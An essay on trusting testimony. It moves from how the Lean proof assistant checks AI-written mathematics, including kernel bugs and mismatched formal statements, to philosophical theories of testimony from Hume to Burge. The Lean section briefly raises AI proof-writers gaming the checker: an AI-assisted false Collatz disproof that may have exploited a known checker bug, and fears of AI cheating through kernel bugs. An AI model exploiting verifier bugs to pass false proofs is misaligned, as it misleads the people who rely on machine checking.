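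The referees were 99% certain that Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was correct. Hales wanted more certainty, so he started a project to turn the whole argument into a formal proof that a computer could check. He and his collaborators finished it in August 2014, after more than a decade. They found mistakes in the original proof, none of them fatal. The referees had apparently judged well, but no one could confirm this until the computer had finished checking.

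### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing and checking formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura launched it in 2013, and mathematicians have since built a large shared library for it called Mathlib. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026) gives a small example. Call a number n odd if there is a whole number k for which n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, an author has to supply k. Lean accepts the proof if k is 1 and rejects it if k is 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, not 3.

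That is a certificate much like Cole's, but Lean also handles claims about infinitely many numbers. To prove that the square of every odd number is odd, the author starts with any odd number n = 2k + 1 and has to supply a whole number m such that n² = 2m + 1. He can use m = 2k² + 2k, because (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. Instead of writing out the algebra, he can use a tactic, a program that looks for the missing steps. The tactic may be full of mistakes or deliberately sabotaged, but Lean turns whatever the tactic finds into a complete proof and passes it to a small program called the kernel, which checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

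Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design in terms of certificates. A small trusted kernel checks the proofs, so readers don't have to trust them or rely on the author's reputation to judge whether they are correct. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* argues that Lean relieves a "trust bottleneck" because mathematicians no longer have to fall back on familiar authors and journals. With a formal proof, they can build on a stranger's work.

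The claim can even come from a machine. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, describes such a case in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on his blog Xena. In July 2026 a colleague sent him twelve pages in which an AI model claimed to settle a sixty-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's with a counterexample. Buzzard had once spent a week working hard on the question himself. He refused to read the pages and asked for a formal version. Four hours later he received 1,076 lines of Lean, written by another AI model. He looked through the file to make sure it contained only mathematics, since Lean code can also delete files. He then ran it on his laptop and knew in under five minutes that the counterexample was genuine.

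### What a user of Lean still has to trust

Even without trusting the model, Buzzard had to trust Lean's kernel, its axioms, his laptop and his own reading of the theorem stated in the file. Any of these can go wrong, some more often than others.

The kernel failed publicly in the same month. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. As de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel did not check one part of a complicated kind of definition, so an expression that made no sense could go undetected there. Kiran Gopinathan extracted a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had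 a repair ready an hour after he reported it. Six days earlier they had fixed another fault, which, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an AI model.

Careful users also run a second, separately written checker, but the false disproof got past that too. The second checker, nanoda, had an unrelated bug. Its developers had already fixed it, but a week-old copy still accepted the file. De Moura points out that the proof needed a different bug in each program, so an up-to-date second checker would have caught it. That is fair, but someone who goes looking for bugs can pick one in each checker that lets the same false proof through, even though separate programmers may well make unrelated mistakes. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

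Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, compared the second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that it won't start either (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). He said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Several such cases appeared within days. De Moura reports that a security-focused AI system found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's other complaint, that Lean puts the machinery for complicated definitions inside its kernel, holds up better. The Collatz bug was in that machinery. Isabelle builds such definitions from simpler principles outside its kernel, though Paulson admits that it has had bugs too.

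The Lean developer Joachim Breitner went further and produced con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. AI models wrote both the checker and the proof under his supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which seems circular, but a programming mistake in con-leche could make it accept a falsehood only if the official kernel had already accepted a false proof about con-leche. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura concedes that the software that turns con-leche into a running program might contain bugs. Breitner therefore made a second version in another programming language, reasoning that the same fault is unlikely to occur in both. Some fear that AI systems will cheat by exploiting such bugs, but Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen one try unless somebody asked it to.

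Lean's axioms are slightly stronger than the usual foundation of mathematics, the set theory ZFC, though few mathematicians worry about the difference. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino and Bresolin, 2026) restates the exact comparison. Lean's logic is free of contradiction if and only if ZFC remains so after adding infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sets so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist.

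A more practical worry is that an author may add an axiom of his own. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a spoof proof, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a bug in how Lean extracted slices of text. By Lean's logical definition, a slice taken from an extremely distant position was empty, but the compiled program returned the whole text. The spoof treated both results as true and derived Fermat's theorem from the contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used a command that adds an axiom that the compiled program is always right. A user can see this extra axiom by asking Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem.

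Computers also make mistakes, but a random fault is unlikely to produce the same wrong verdict on several machines. Finding a powerful enough machine may be harder. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until he had run it, so the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He was then testing the company's claim on equipment it had arranged. It would be odd to suspect a trick, but it is better if other people repeat the run elsewhere.

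### Whether Lean checked the right theorem

A kernel can establish only that a proof matches its formal statement. Somebody still has to read the statement, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a reader can miss a slip. Buzzard writes a line of Lean which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

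No sound kernel would accept a proof of that version, so anyone who tried to prove it would discover the error. Mistakes that make a theorem too weak are more dangerous. If the author had required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of it.

Someone who knows Lean can read a short statement in a minute if it uses only definitions from Mathlib, which experts have checked. But Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate of them carefully.

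He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that its system managed to prove it. The theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a mistaken definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a mistake that let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so a successful proof doesn't rule out that kind of mistake.

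AI systems can now write formal mathematics much faster than people can read it. Buzzard says one model produced 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, while people took nine years to write the 2.3 million lines of Mathlib. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to formalise the subject, but warns that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

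In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It soon withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code. Three papers are too few to prove much, but a wrong sign is the kind of error that a tired referee can miss and Lean's kernel would catch. However, by Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of the 290 results that have it doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A hearer who learns that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" should therefore ask which theorem the code proves.

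A formal proof may also not match the written proof that accompanies it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and formalised it in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument. This gives no reason to doubt the theorem, because the Lean proof does not depend on the written one. But a reader of the written proof cannot assume that the computer checked its steps.

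### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the primes are spread among the other numbers. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper for people to read.

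A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct. The statement was the easiest part to check because Mathlib already contained one that specialists had vetted long before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people ran the code and got identical results. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's word for word. Several checkers, including Breitner's two verified ones, then accepted a copy of the proof in a form that could not run hidden code.

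Torres notes that a very different proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems AI models had helped them find. A non-specialist who heard about both proofs that evening had good reason to treat them differently, although Masullo's was the one a person could read.

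She would still be relying on testimony, because very few people will ever run 17 million lines of Lean, and everybody else has to believe those who say they did. But their claim is much simpler than a referee's, which rests on his own judgement of hundreds of difficult steps. They say only that a program finished and accepted the proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can check that.

Mathematicians have begun to use formal proofs as public guarantees. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes them as a kind of time-stamp that lets researchers claim a theorem before they have written an explanation of it. Tristan Buckmaster, who works on fluid equations, held back a result because Lean had not finished checking it.

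### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Cole's equation proves that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but doesn't explain why it has those factors. Nobody minds much, since there may be no interesting reason, but people do want an explanation for the Riemann hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's comment on the proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

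Mathematicians had come across this gap between certainty and understanding before AI wrote their proofs. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a critic of Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture, asked Lean users to check a theorem of his own. He had been obsessed with its proof for much of 2019 and still had some small doubts. A team led by Johan Commelin confirmed it with only minor corrections, and de Moura says they simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze already had the ideas behind the theorem, and Lean could settle his doubts about whether it was true. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians are certain of the result but must still look for the ideas.

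The mathematician Terence Tao wants the profession to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls digestion, which includes explaining a result and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". A kernel seems unable to help anyone choose between the two proofs, since it accepts both. It also accepts results of no interest, and Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 is 35. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that journals have to judge whether a paper is interesting as well as whether it is correct.

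Still, the people trying to understand Alpöge's proof are much better off than Gianna's listeners, because they can examine every lemma. They can find out which lemmas the proof mainly depends on and try to reuse them on other problems. But the proof is very long. Alpöge explained that he had released only the code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician over thirteen years to read at fifty pages a day.

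## Reductionism: trust needs reasons

Almost everyone who believes that the Riemann hypothesis is true believes it because somebody told them so. Reductionists about testimony hold that being told something is never enough by itself to justify believing it. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if she has positive reasons to think the speaker's testimony reliable, those reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony, and she has no unanswered defeater.

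Reductionism is named for its claim that trusting what people say reduces to perception, memory and inference, which a hearer can use without trusting anyone. She hears the words, remembers how similar reports turned out, and infers that this one is probably true. On this view, the speaker's word alone gives her no reason to believe the report.

Reductionists mainly worry about gullibility. Suppose an anonymous blogger writes that the council is about to close a bridge. You have no reason to doubt him, but only because you know nothing about him. If having no reason to doubt people were enough to justify believing them, you could stay justified by finding out as little as possible about them.

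Jennifer Lackey has a stranger example. You see some aliens drop a notebook, in which you seem to read, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence against it, but you also have no evidence that the marks mean what they would in English, or that the notebook isn't a joke. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers would say you may believe it anyway. The blogger example is a better test, because bloggers are familiar to most people.

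Fricker argues that hearers need reasons to trust a speaker because people quite often say false things, whether dishonestly or by mistake. If a significant share of mushrooms are poisonous, you should not conclude that one is safe merely because it is a mushroom. She thinks the same goes for statements, and calls a blanket right to trust speakers "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

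### Hume's account

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave reductionism its classic form in *Of Miracles*, a chapter of a 1748 book. He argued that we cannot discover by reasoning alone that reports match facts, just as someone who had never seen fire could not work out that it burns wood. In his view, we trust witnesses and historians only "because we are accustomed to find a conformity between" testimony and reality.

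Hume also says experience has taught us that speakers have fairly good memories, usually prefer to tell the truth, and feel ashamed when caught lying. If we had not learned this, he says, we would have no confidence in testimony. He notes that we don't believe a man who is delirious or a notorious liar.

It follows that trust should vary with experience. Hume says the strength of testimony depends on how regularly that kind of report has gone with that kind of fact. He tells hearers to be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they say, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently. The chapter is famous for applying this general account to miracles, but the account does not depend on what he says about them.

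Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume’s Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that readers have misunderstood which regularities Hume had in mind. On this reading, Hume relies on knowledge of human nature as well as a tally of past reports. His remarks about memory and shame support this reading. Knowledge of human nature matters in practice because a hearer who knows why people lie can at least ask whether a new kind of witness has a motive, even though a tally of past reports would not help her.

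### Whether testimony in general deserves trust

Global reductionists try to justify trust in testimony as a whole. If a friend says that he has a new puppy, they think the hearer's justification has this form:

1. My friend said that he has a new puppy.
2. Most of what people say is true.
3. So my friend probably has a new puppy.

The hearer knows that her friend made the claim because she heard it. It is harder to establish that most of what people say is true, and Coady argued in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody can do it. Suppose the hearer checks what Alice says by asking Bill, and checks Bill by asking Carly. Carly's reliability then needs support too, so the hearer must either go back to Alice, whose word she was trying to check, or find a fourth person, who would also need checking.

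The hearer could instead count only the reports that she has compared with the facts herself. But Coady thought it absurd to suggest that anyone had done enough "field-work" for that. He listed things that people believe without checking, from the circulation of the blood to the distance of the stars, to show how much of that work they have not done. Appealing to human nature does not help much, because even our belief that liars tend to lose their reputations rests in good part on what other people have told us.

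Shogenji (2006), in *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, replies that a hearer can check testimony without observing the thing reported. Suppose people tell you that it is snowing in Maine and that southbound trains usually come from there, and you look at the roof of a southbound train. If testimony is generally credible, you should expect to see snow on the roof, but otherwise you have no particular reason to expect any. Seeing snow therefore gives you some evidence that testimony is credible.

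Shogenji argues that this is not circular, even though you relied on testimony about where the trains come from. You did not have to assume the testimony was true. You assumed only that people had said it, and then tested the hypothesis that what people say is generally credible. A bare roof would have counted against the hypothesis.

That seems a good answer to the charge of circularity. It also means that people have done much more field-work than Coady allowed, mostly without noticing. A bus arrives at the time on the timetable, or a shop turns out to be where a neighbour said it was. Each match is weak evidence that testimony is reliable, but an ordinary adult has seen thousands of them.

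Coady's objection is more radical. Hume held that we learn only from experience that reports match the facts. If so, experience could have taught us the opposite. Coady asks us to imagine a community of Martians whose reports never match the facts, and argues that we could not understand them as making reports at all. Suppose an explorer wants to know whether a certain sound means "that is bitter". She can find out only by noticing that the Martians make it when they taste bitter things. If they make it regardless of the taste, she has no grounds for that translation, so she cannot accuse them of lying about the food. Coady concludes that there can be no testimony for Hume to investigate unless speakers are already somewhat reliable.

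Shogenji replies that the explorer can treat the speakers' reliability as a hypothesis to test instead of presuming it. She tests two guesses together: that "amer" means "bitter", and that the speakers mostly tell the truth. Suppose she starts with a 1% chance that both are right. If they are, a speaker will say "amer" for nine in ten bitter foods, and if not, for one in ten. If the speaker says it for the first bitter food, the chance that both guesses are right rises to about 8%. It rises to 45% after a second food and 88% after a third, if the tastings are independent. She should also offer sugar, in case "amer" just means "food".

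If the tests keep failing, she has no translation and therefore no testimony. Coady is right that she could never discover a language in which every report was false, but it does not follow that she had to trust anyone at the start.

Even if Coady's argument works, it gives a hearer little help in deciding whether to believe a particular report. Fricker accepts that a language would wither or change its meaning if people lied too much, but thinks they could lie a great deal before that happened. The argument also sets no limit on how often any one speaker lies. And people could teach the explorer all their words for food and trees while being quite wrong about what causes disease.

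This leads to a third objection to global reductionism. Fricker argues that testimony is a "rag-bag category". How often people are right depends on what they are talking about and how well placed they are to know it. *Conceptualizing Credibility of Testimony* gives the example of reports about NATO's bombing of Kosovo in 1999. If you have checked mostly bus times and weather forecasts, finding that 95 of every 100 reports were true is little evidence that war reports are reliable, because one side may have influenced the story and the news agency may have been unable to verify it.

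The example of the snow on the train has the same limitation. It supports trusting what people say about weather and railways much more than what they say about bombing. This objection applies less to Hume's account than to the argument about the puppy, because Hume asked about particular kinds of report. But a hearer who divides testimony into narrower kinds will have checked fewer examples of each.

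### Reasons about this speaker

Fricker agrees with Coady that global reductionism is hopeless, but thinks nobody needs it. On her view, known as local reductionism, a hearer needs reasons to think that the particular speaker is sincere and competent about the particular statement. The hearer may have such reasons without knowing how much of what people say is true. For example, the friend with the puppy has nothing to gain by inventing it and can hardly be mistaken about whether he owns a dog.

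The hearer can use the speaker's track record, but Fricker thinks it is better to understand why the speaker is making the claim. She mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food from the person who feeds it every day, until one day that person wrings its neck. She says the chicken would have been less surprised if it had understood what its feeder wanted. Someone who is wrong about many things can still be right about what he had for breakfast, and a generally trustworthy person may be a poor guide to a quarrel she is emotionally involved in.

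Fricker asks hearers to stay alert to signs of dishonesty or error throughout the conversation, which they can do without thinking about it and without investigating every speaker. If they notice none, they may take the speaker to be sincere, and to be competent on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names, where they work, or what is on the table in front of them. "Well, she seemed perfectly normal" can then be an adequate defence of a belief. On harder subjects, the hearer needs to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

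Shogenji objects that allowing hearers to presume so much comes close to giving up reductionism. Fricker answers that the hearer still monitors the speaker and would notice if something were wrong. Her answer depends on people's ability to notice, and experiments on detecting lies give some reason to doubt that ability.

Another difficulty is that the hearer's reasons may themselves rest on testimony. A patient may trust a surgeon partly because of a certificate on the wall, but the certificate is testimony from a medical college the patient has never visited. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition, the certificate gives her no justification unless she can trace its support back to something other than testimony. Fricker is less strict. She asks for evidence that does not depend on the word of the speaker in question, and lets hearers draw on a picture of the world they formed partly by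 believing what they were told as children.

Her version is much easier to follow in practice, and it explains how an adult can have good reasons to trust one person and not another. But it does not fully reduce testimony to perception, memory and inference. The patient's reasons for trusting the surgeon still depend on things she once accepted from other people, the first of which she probably accepted without any reasons.

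### Small children and helpful strangers

Suppose a father tells his three-year-old that there is milk in the fridge. It seems reasonable for her to believe him, but critics of reductionism say she has not lived long enough to collect evidence of his reliability. If they are right, reductionists have to say that small children learn almost nothing from their parents, which is hard to believe.

Fricker replies that children learn to lie early, so they may also understand early that a speaker can say something false. She suggests that anyone who still finds her theory too demanding may really be objecting to the general idea that people must be able to justify what they know. She may be right, but this does not explain what justifies the three-year-old's beliefs.

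Shogenji has a better answer, which uses the point about "amer". Parents deliberately say "milk" while pouring milk and "dog" while pointing at a dog. By the time the girl can understand a sentence about milk in the fridge, she has often seen her parents' words match what was in front of her. The experience that taught her the language also gives her evidence that they usually tell the truth.

The girl could not put this argument into words, and Shogenji does not require her to. He asks only whether her perceptions and memories would support her trust if someone drew the right inferences from them. Critics may feel that he credits her with reasoning she has not done. Her evidence is also much better for some statements than for others. If her father says that her grandmother was born in Lisbon, her only evidence is that he is usually right about milk and dogs, which gives her a weak reason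 to believe him.

For adults, critics usually use the example of a stranger giving directions. You arrive in a new country and ask someone in the street where your hotel is, and he says it is three blocks down the road. You do not know him, and you may not know whether people there answer such questions honestly. Yet you seem justified in believing him. If you are, local reductionists must find positive reasons for your belief in a conversation of a few seconds.

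Gelfert (2019), in *Beyond the ‘Null Setting’*, observes that philosophers tend to build their theories on highly stylised examples like this one. A real traveller would have more evidence. She probably chose someone with a shopping bag over someone with a suitcase. She approached him, so he did not pick her out as a victim. He could easily have said that he did not know, and he gains nothing by sending her the wrong way. This evidence is not conclusive, but it is more than she has about the anonymous blogger.

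Kenyon (2013), in *Noninferentialism and testimonial belief fixation*, similarly argues that a hearer who believes a claim immediately may still have reasons for believing it. The philosopher Robert Audi had described asking someone the time, hearing that it is nine o'clock, and straightaway believing it. Kenyon doubts that the exchange is ever so simple, because hearers take in a great deal from the context, and psychologists have found that people can make complicated judgements without being aware of how they reached them.

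According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenyon defends local reductionism on the grounds that context can supply reasons even when the hearer knows very little about the speaker. But Kenyon warns that psychology does not clearly support the view that hearers make inferences, because nobody has drawn a sharp line between inferring something and just believing it.

Other reductionists say the hearer looks for the best explanation of the speaker's words. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* quotes Gilbert Harman, who thought accepting testimony could involve two such inferences. The traveller first infers that the stranger says "three blocks" because he believes it, not because he is joking or has misspoken. She then infers that he believes it because he has seen the hotel there, not because he is confusing it with another. If either explanation is poor, she should not believe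 him.

The most serious rival explanation is probably that the stranger does not know and is too polite to say so. In a later chapter, *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Receipt of Testimony*, Fricker argues that hearers can usually reach the favourable explanation because of a social rule that people should assert only what they know. A stranger who follows that rule will admit when he does not know. The traveller can also test him a little by asking what is next door to the hotel, since someone who is guessing may become vague.

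But she has never met him, so she can judge how likely he is to follow the rule only from her experience of other people. Shogenji uses the stranger to argue for global reductionism for this reason. The two kinds of reductionism are therefore closer than they first appear. Fricker is right that the traveller must ask about this man and this question, but the traveller's answers come largely from general knowledge of how people behave when asked for directions.

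The example also proves less than critics suppose. A lost traveller has good reason to follow even doubtful directions, because trying them takes only five minutes and standing still will not get her to the hotel. Following them does not show that she fully believes the stranger, or that she should.

### When no check will ever come

The traveller will soon find out whether the stranger was right. Suppose instead that a nurse who was alone with your brother when he died tells you that his last words were that he forgave you. There was no recording, so you will never be able to check. For a reductionist, you can judge her claim only by how likely he was to forgive you and by what you know about the nurse and her situation.

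The two explanatory inferences help here because they separate the things that could have gone wrong. The nurse might be saying it out of kindness, but that is less likely if she wrote down the words before she knew who you were, or if she also tells you painful things about his last hours. She might also have misheard him, which is more likely if he was mumbling. After considering all this, you might reasonably believe her, but nothing that happens later will settle any doubts you have about her honesty or her hearing.

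When someone tells you what another person has just said, you can rely on experience of similar reports, because others who were in the room can often confirm whether such reports are right. But if a medium tells you that your brother is at peace in the afterlife, on Hume's account no experience could support the claim, because nobody has ever compared a report of that kind with the facts. Fricker's allowance for everyday matters doesn't cover it either, so you would need a specific reason to think that the medium can find out such things.

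Nobody can put a thermometer at the centre of the Earth, but a geologist who tells you the temperature there can explain how earthquake waves and experiments on molten iron bear on the answer, and other people can repeat the measurements. You therefore have reasons to think her competent. A medium who claims to hear the dead may be just as honest as the geologist, and always right about everyday matters such as train times, but that gives you no reason to think she can hear the dead.

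## Non-reductionism and the views that divide the burden

You ask a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane. You have never heard of it, so she explains that it is in Washington State. You have no particular reason to think her trustworthy or untrustworthy. In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham (2016) uses this exchange to distinguish reductionists, who say that you need positive reasons before you believe her, from non-reductionists, who say that you don't.

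Non-reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing what someone tells her unless she has a defeater, a reason for doubt, that she cannot answer. They often compare testimony with sight. If you see a red door, you may believe it is red without first proving that your eyes work, but you should reconsider if you notice a red lamp above it. Likewise, you may believe a stranger who tells you where she grew up until you learn, say, that she told someone else she grew up in a different place.

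### Reid's two dispositions

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume's, gave the classic defence of the view in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He thought God had given people a tendency to speak the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and a matching tendency to believe what others say, which he called the principle of credulity. According to Reid, telling the truth comes naturally, while lying needs a motive, so even habitual liars mostly tell the truth. Believing everything works quite well when people are mostly truthful, though it would be disastrous if they spoke at random.

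Reid also argued against Hume that if people learned to trust testimony by finding that it matched the facts, small children would be the most suspicious hearers, and adults would grow more trusting with experience. But children believe almost anything until somebody deceives them, so experience seems to teach people when not to trust.

This is good evidence about where trust comes from, but it doesn't show that trust is reasonable, since small children also do unreasonable things by instinct, such as putting almost anything in their mouths. Reid needs the further claim that people usually tell the truth, and Hume would say that only experience can support it. Reid could answer that people also rely on their eyes before checking them, and can check one sense only by using others. The comparison is fair up to a point, but only testimony can come from someone who wants you to be wrong.

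Reid wanted people to outgrow their credulity. In a passage reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he writes that credulity makes children fit for education, and that if they later use their reason properly, they will separate the good teaching from the bad. He admits that most people never do this, and that reason has "little or no share" in forming their opinions. Even so, he thought hardly any education was worse than none. He was willing to let children pick up many errors because they would otherwise learn so little.

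### Burge's argument from reason

Reid relied on a fact about human beings that might have been otherwise. In a 1993 paper called "Content Preservation", Tyler Burge tried to show from the nature of reason alone that hearers may trust speakers. According to his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept anything that she understands and that someone presents to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. He calls this an entitlement because she can have it without being able to explain what supports her belief. His argument has three steps:

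1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because it takes a being with beliefs and reasons to produce one.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because a rational being forms its beliefs in ways that usually work and corrects its mistakes.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.

Burge means this to cover every rational source. Graham remarks that the speaker could be a Martian or an intelligent blob.

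One objection is that lying can be rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth, whatever the speaker's own interests. A liar may be pursuing her interests sensibly, but her reason is working against one of its own functions. You may presume that a speaker is not doing this unless you have grounds to suspect a special interest.

Graham raises three doubts. First, a thing can have a function without reliably fulfilling it. A rabbit's mechanism for detecting danger may give more false alarms than true ones and still keep the rabbit alive. In the same way, reason might have the function of presenting truth even if speakers presented it less than half the time. Second, people learn much of what they report through perception, and by 2003 Burge no longer thought that reasoning alone could show perception to be reliable. Third, reason might have the function of reaching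 the truth regardless of anyone's interests without having the function of sharing it, just as a miser can keep accurate accounts and show them to nobody.

These doubts seem enough to defeat the attempt to derive trust from reason alone. The Acceptance Principle could still be true, and Graham grants it for the sake of argument. But its support would have to come from facts about how people behave, which is roughly what Reid started from.

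### Knowing a theorem on someone's word

A mathematician who has proved a theorem knows it a priori, since her grounds do not include anything she has seen or heard. Burge argues that a person she tells can also know it a priori. He compares hearing with the use of memory in a long proof. When the mathematician relies at line forty on her memory of line three, she does not add "I seem to remember line three" as a premise, because memory only keeps the line available. Burge thinks hearing can do the same between two people. The hearer has to hear the words, but their sound is not part of the hearer's grounds for the theorem.

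Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, objects that the hearer's grounds include the fact that someone told her, which she can know only through her senses. Suppose John shows you a proof and you work through it. The steps of the proof justify your belief, and John only explains how you came across them. But if John tells you that it is raining, your justification is that he said so. Someone who has only been told that a theorem is true seems to be in the same position as someone who has been told about the rain.

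Burge notes that hearers perceive words, but the beliefs they form are usually about other things, such as numbers or zebras. Hearers are also unaware of any reasoning from the words to the belief. He concludes that perceiving the words is not part of their grounds for the belief. Malmgren replies with the example of someone who sees the lights on in a professor's office and comes to believe that he is in. She has not seen the professor and may not notice herself reasoning, but her belief plainly rests on what she saw. Malmgren adds that if understanding a speaker needs no support from the senses, it is hard to see why a hearer could not learn a priori that tomatoes grow on vines.

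Malmgren seems right, and the difference matters when someone questions the speaker's reliability. In another of her examples, Professor X tells you a theorem he has just proved, and Professor Y then tells you that X is highly unreliable. If you have only X's word, you should stop believing the theorem until you find out that Y has been spreading lies about X. You can ignore Y's warning if you have followed the proof yourself.

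Some philosophers defend the broader idea that hearers take over whatever evidence the speaker has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem for this view. One detective has excellent evidence that Steph, acting alone, stole the curry from a restaurant. Another has excellent evidence that Seth, acting alone, stole it. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem to have good reason to believe them, and your evidence is that they agree. If you had instead taken over the evidence of both, you would have strong evidence against each of two people, which would not support the claim that there was exactly one thief.

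### The blogger and the aliens

Reductionists say that people who follow the non-reductionist rule will be gullible. Patrizio (2024), in *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals*, gives a harsher version of the anonymous blogger example. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Tracy reads a post claiming that the pandemic is a hoax designed to let governments install millions of 5G stations during lockdowns. She has no other evidence about the cause of the pandemic, and she believes the post. She seems gullible even though she seems to have no defeater.

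Lackey's case of a notebook dropped by aliens, which appears to describe hungry tigers, is easier for a non-reductionist to handle. You know that English and tigers both come from Earth. A notebook from another planet that seems to discuss tigers in English is so odd that you should doubt whether you have understood it, and this doubt is an undercutting defeater. But suppose linguists had learned the aliens' language and confirmed the translation. On the non-reductionist view, you could now believe the notebook without knowing whether aliens care about truth or use notebooks for fiction, which still seems too hasty.

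One reply is that having no defeater is not enough if the hearer would not have noticed one. The philosophers Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson require her to be on the lookout for defeaters. In another of Lackey's examples, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn has no reason to doubt it, but he would have believed it even with massive evidence that Kevin was joking, so it is hard to say that he knows it.

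This requirement brings non-reductionists close to Fricker, who also asks hearers to watch for signs of trouble. Roughly, they still differ in that Fricker counts the absence of such signs among the hearer's reasons for trust, while Goldberg and Henderson think the hearer already had a right to believe and has kept it. Experiments can show how good people are at noticing lies. Alertness would help Tracy less than it helps someone talking to a stranger, because an anonymous post has no face or tone of voice to watch.

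Patrizio answers that Tracy has a defeater she failed to acquire. He compares her with Regina, who wakes up on a Wednesday and assumes she has her usual metaphysics class. It is reading week, as she would have seen if she had checked the syllabus. Regina has no evidence against her belief, but she ought to have had some. Similarly, in a world like ours, Tracy could easily have discovered that anonymous posts are a terrible guide to world events, or found evidence against the 5G story. If blog posts in her world went through rigorous peer review and were anonymous only to protect that process, she would not be gullible to believe one.

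This is a sensible way to think about Tracy, but it makes the non-reductionist rule much stricter. If a hearer must know whatever she could easily have found out, she will often need to look into her source. Patrizio insists that she still does not need positive reasons for trust. In practice, though, a few minutes spent looking for reasons to doubt a blogger will usually also turn up any reasons to trust him.

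### Truths gained and errors avoided

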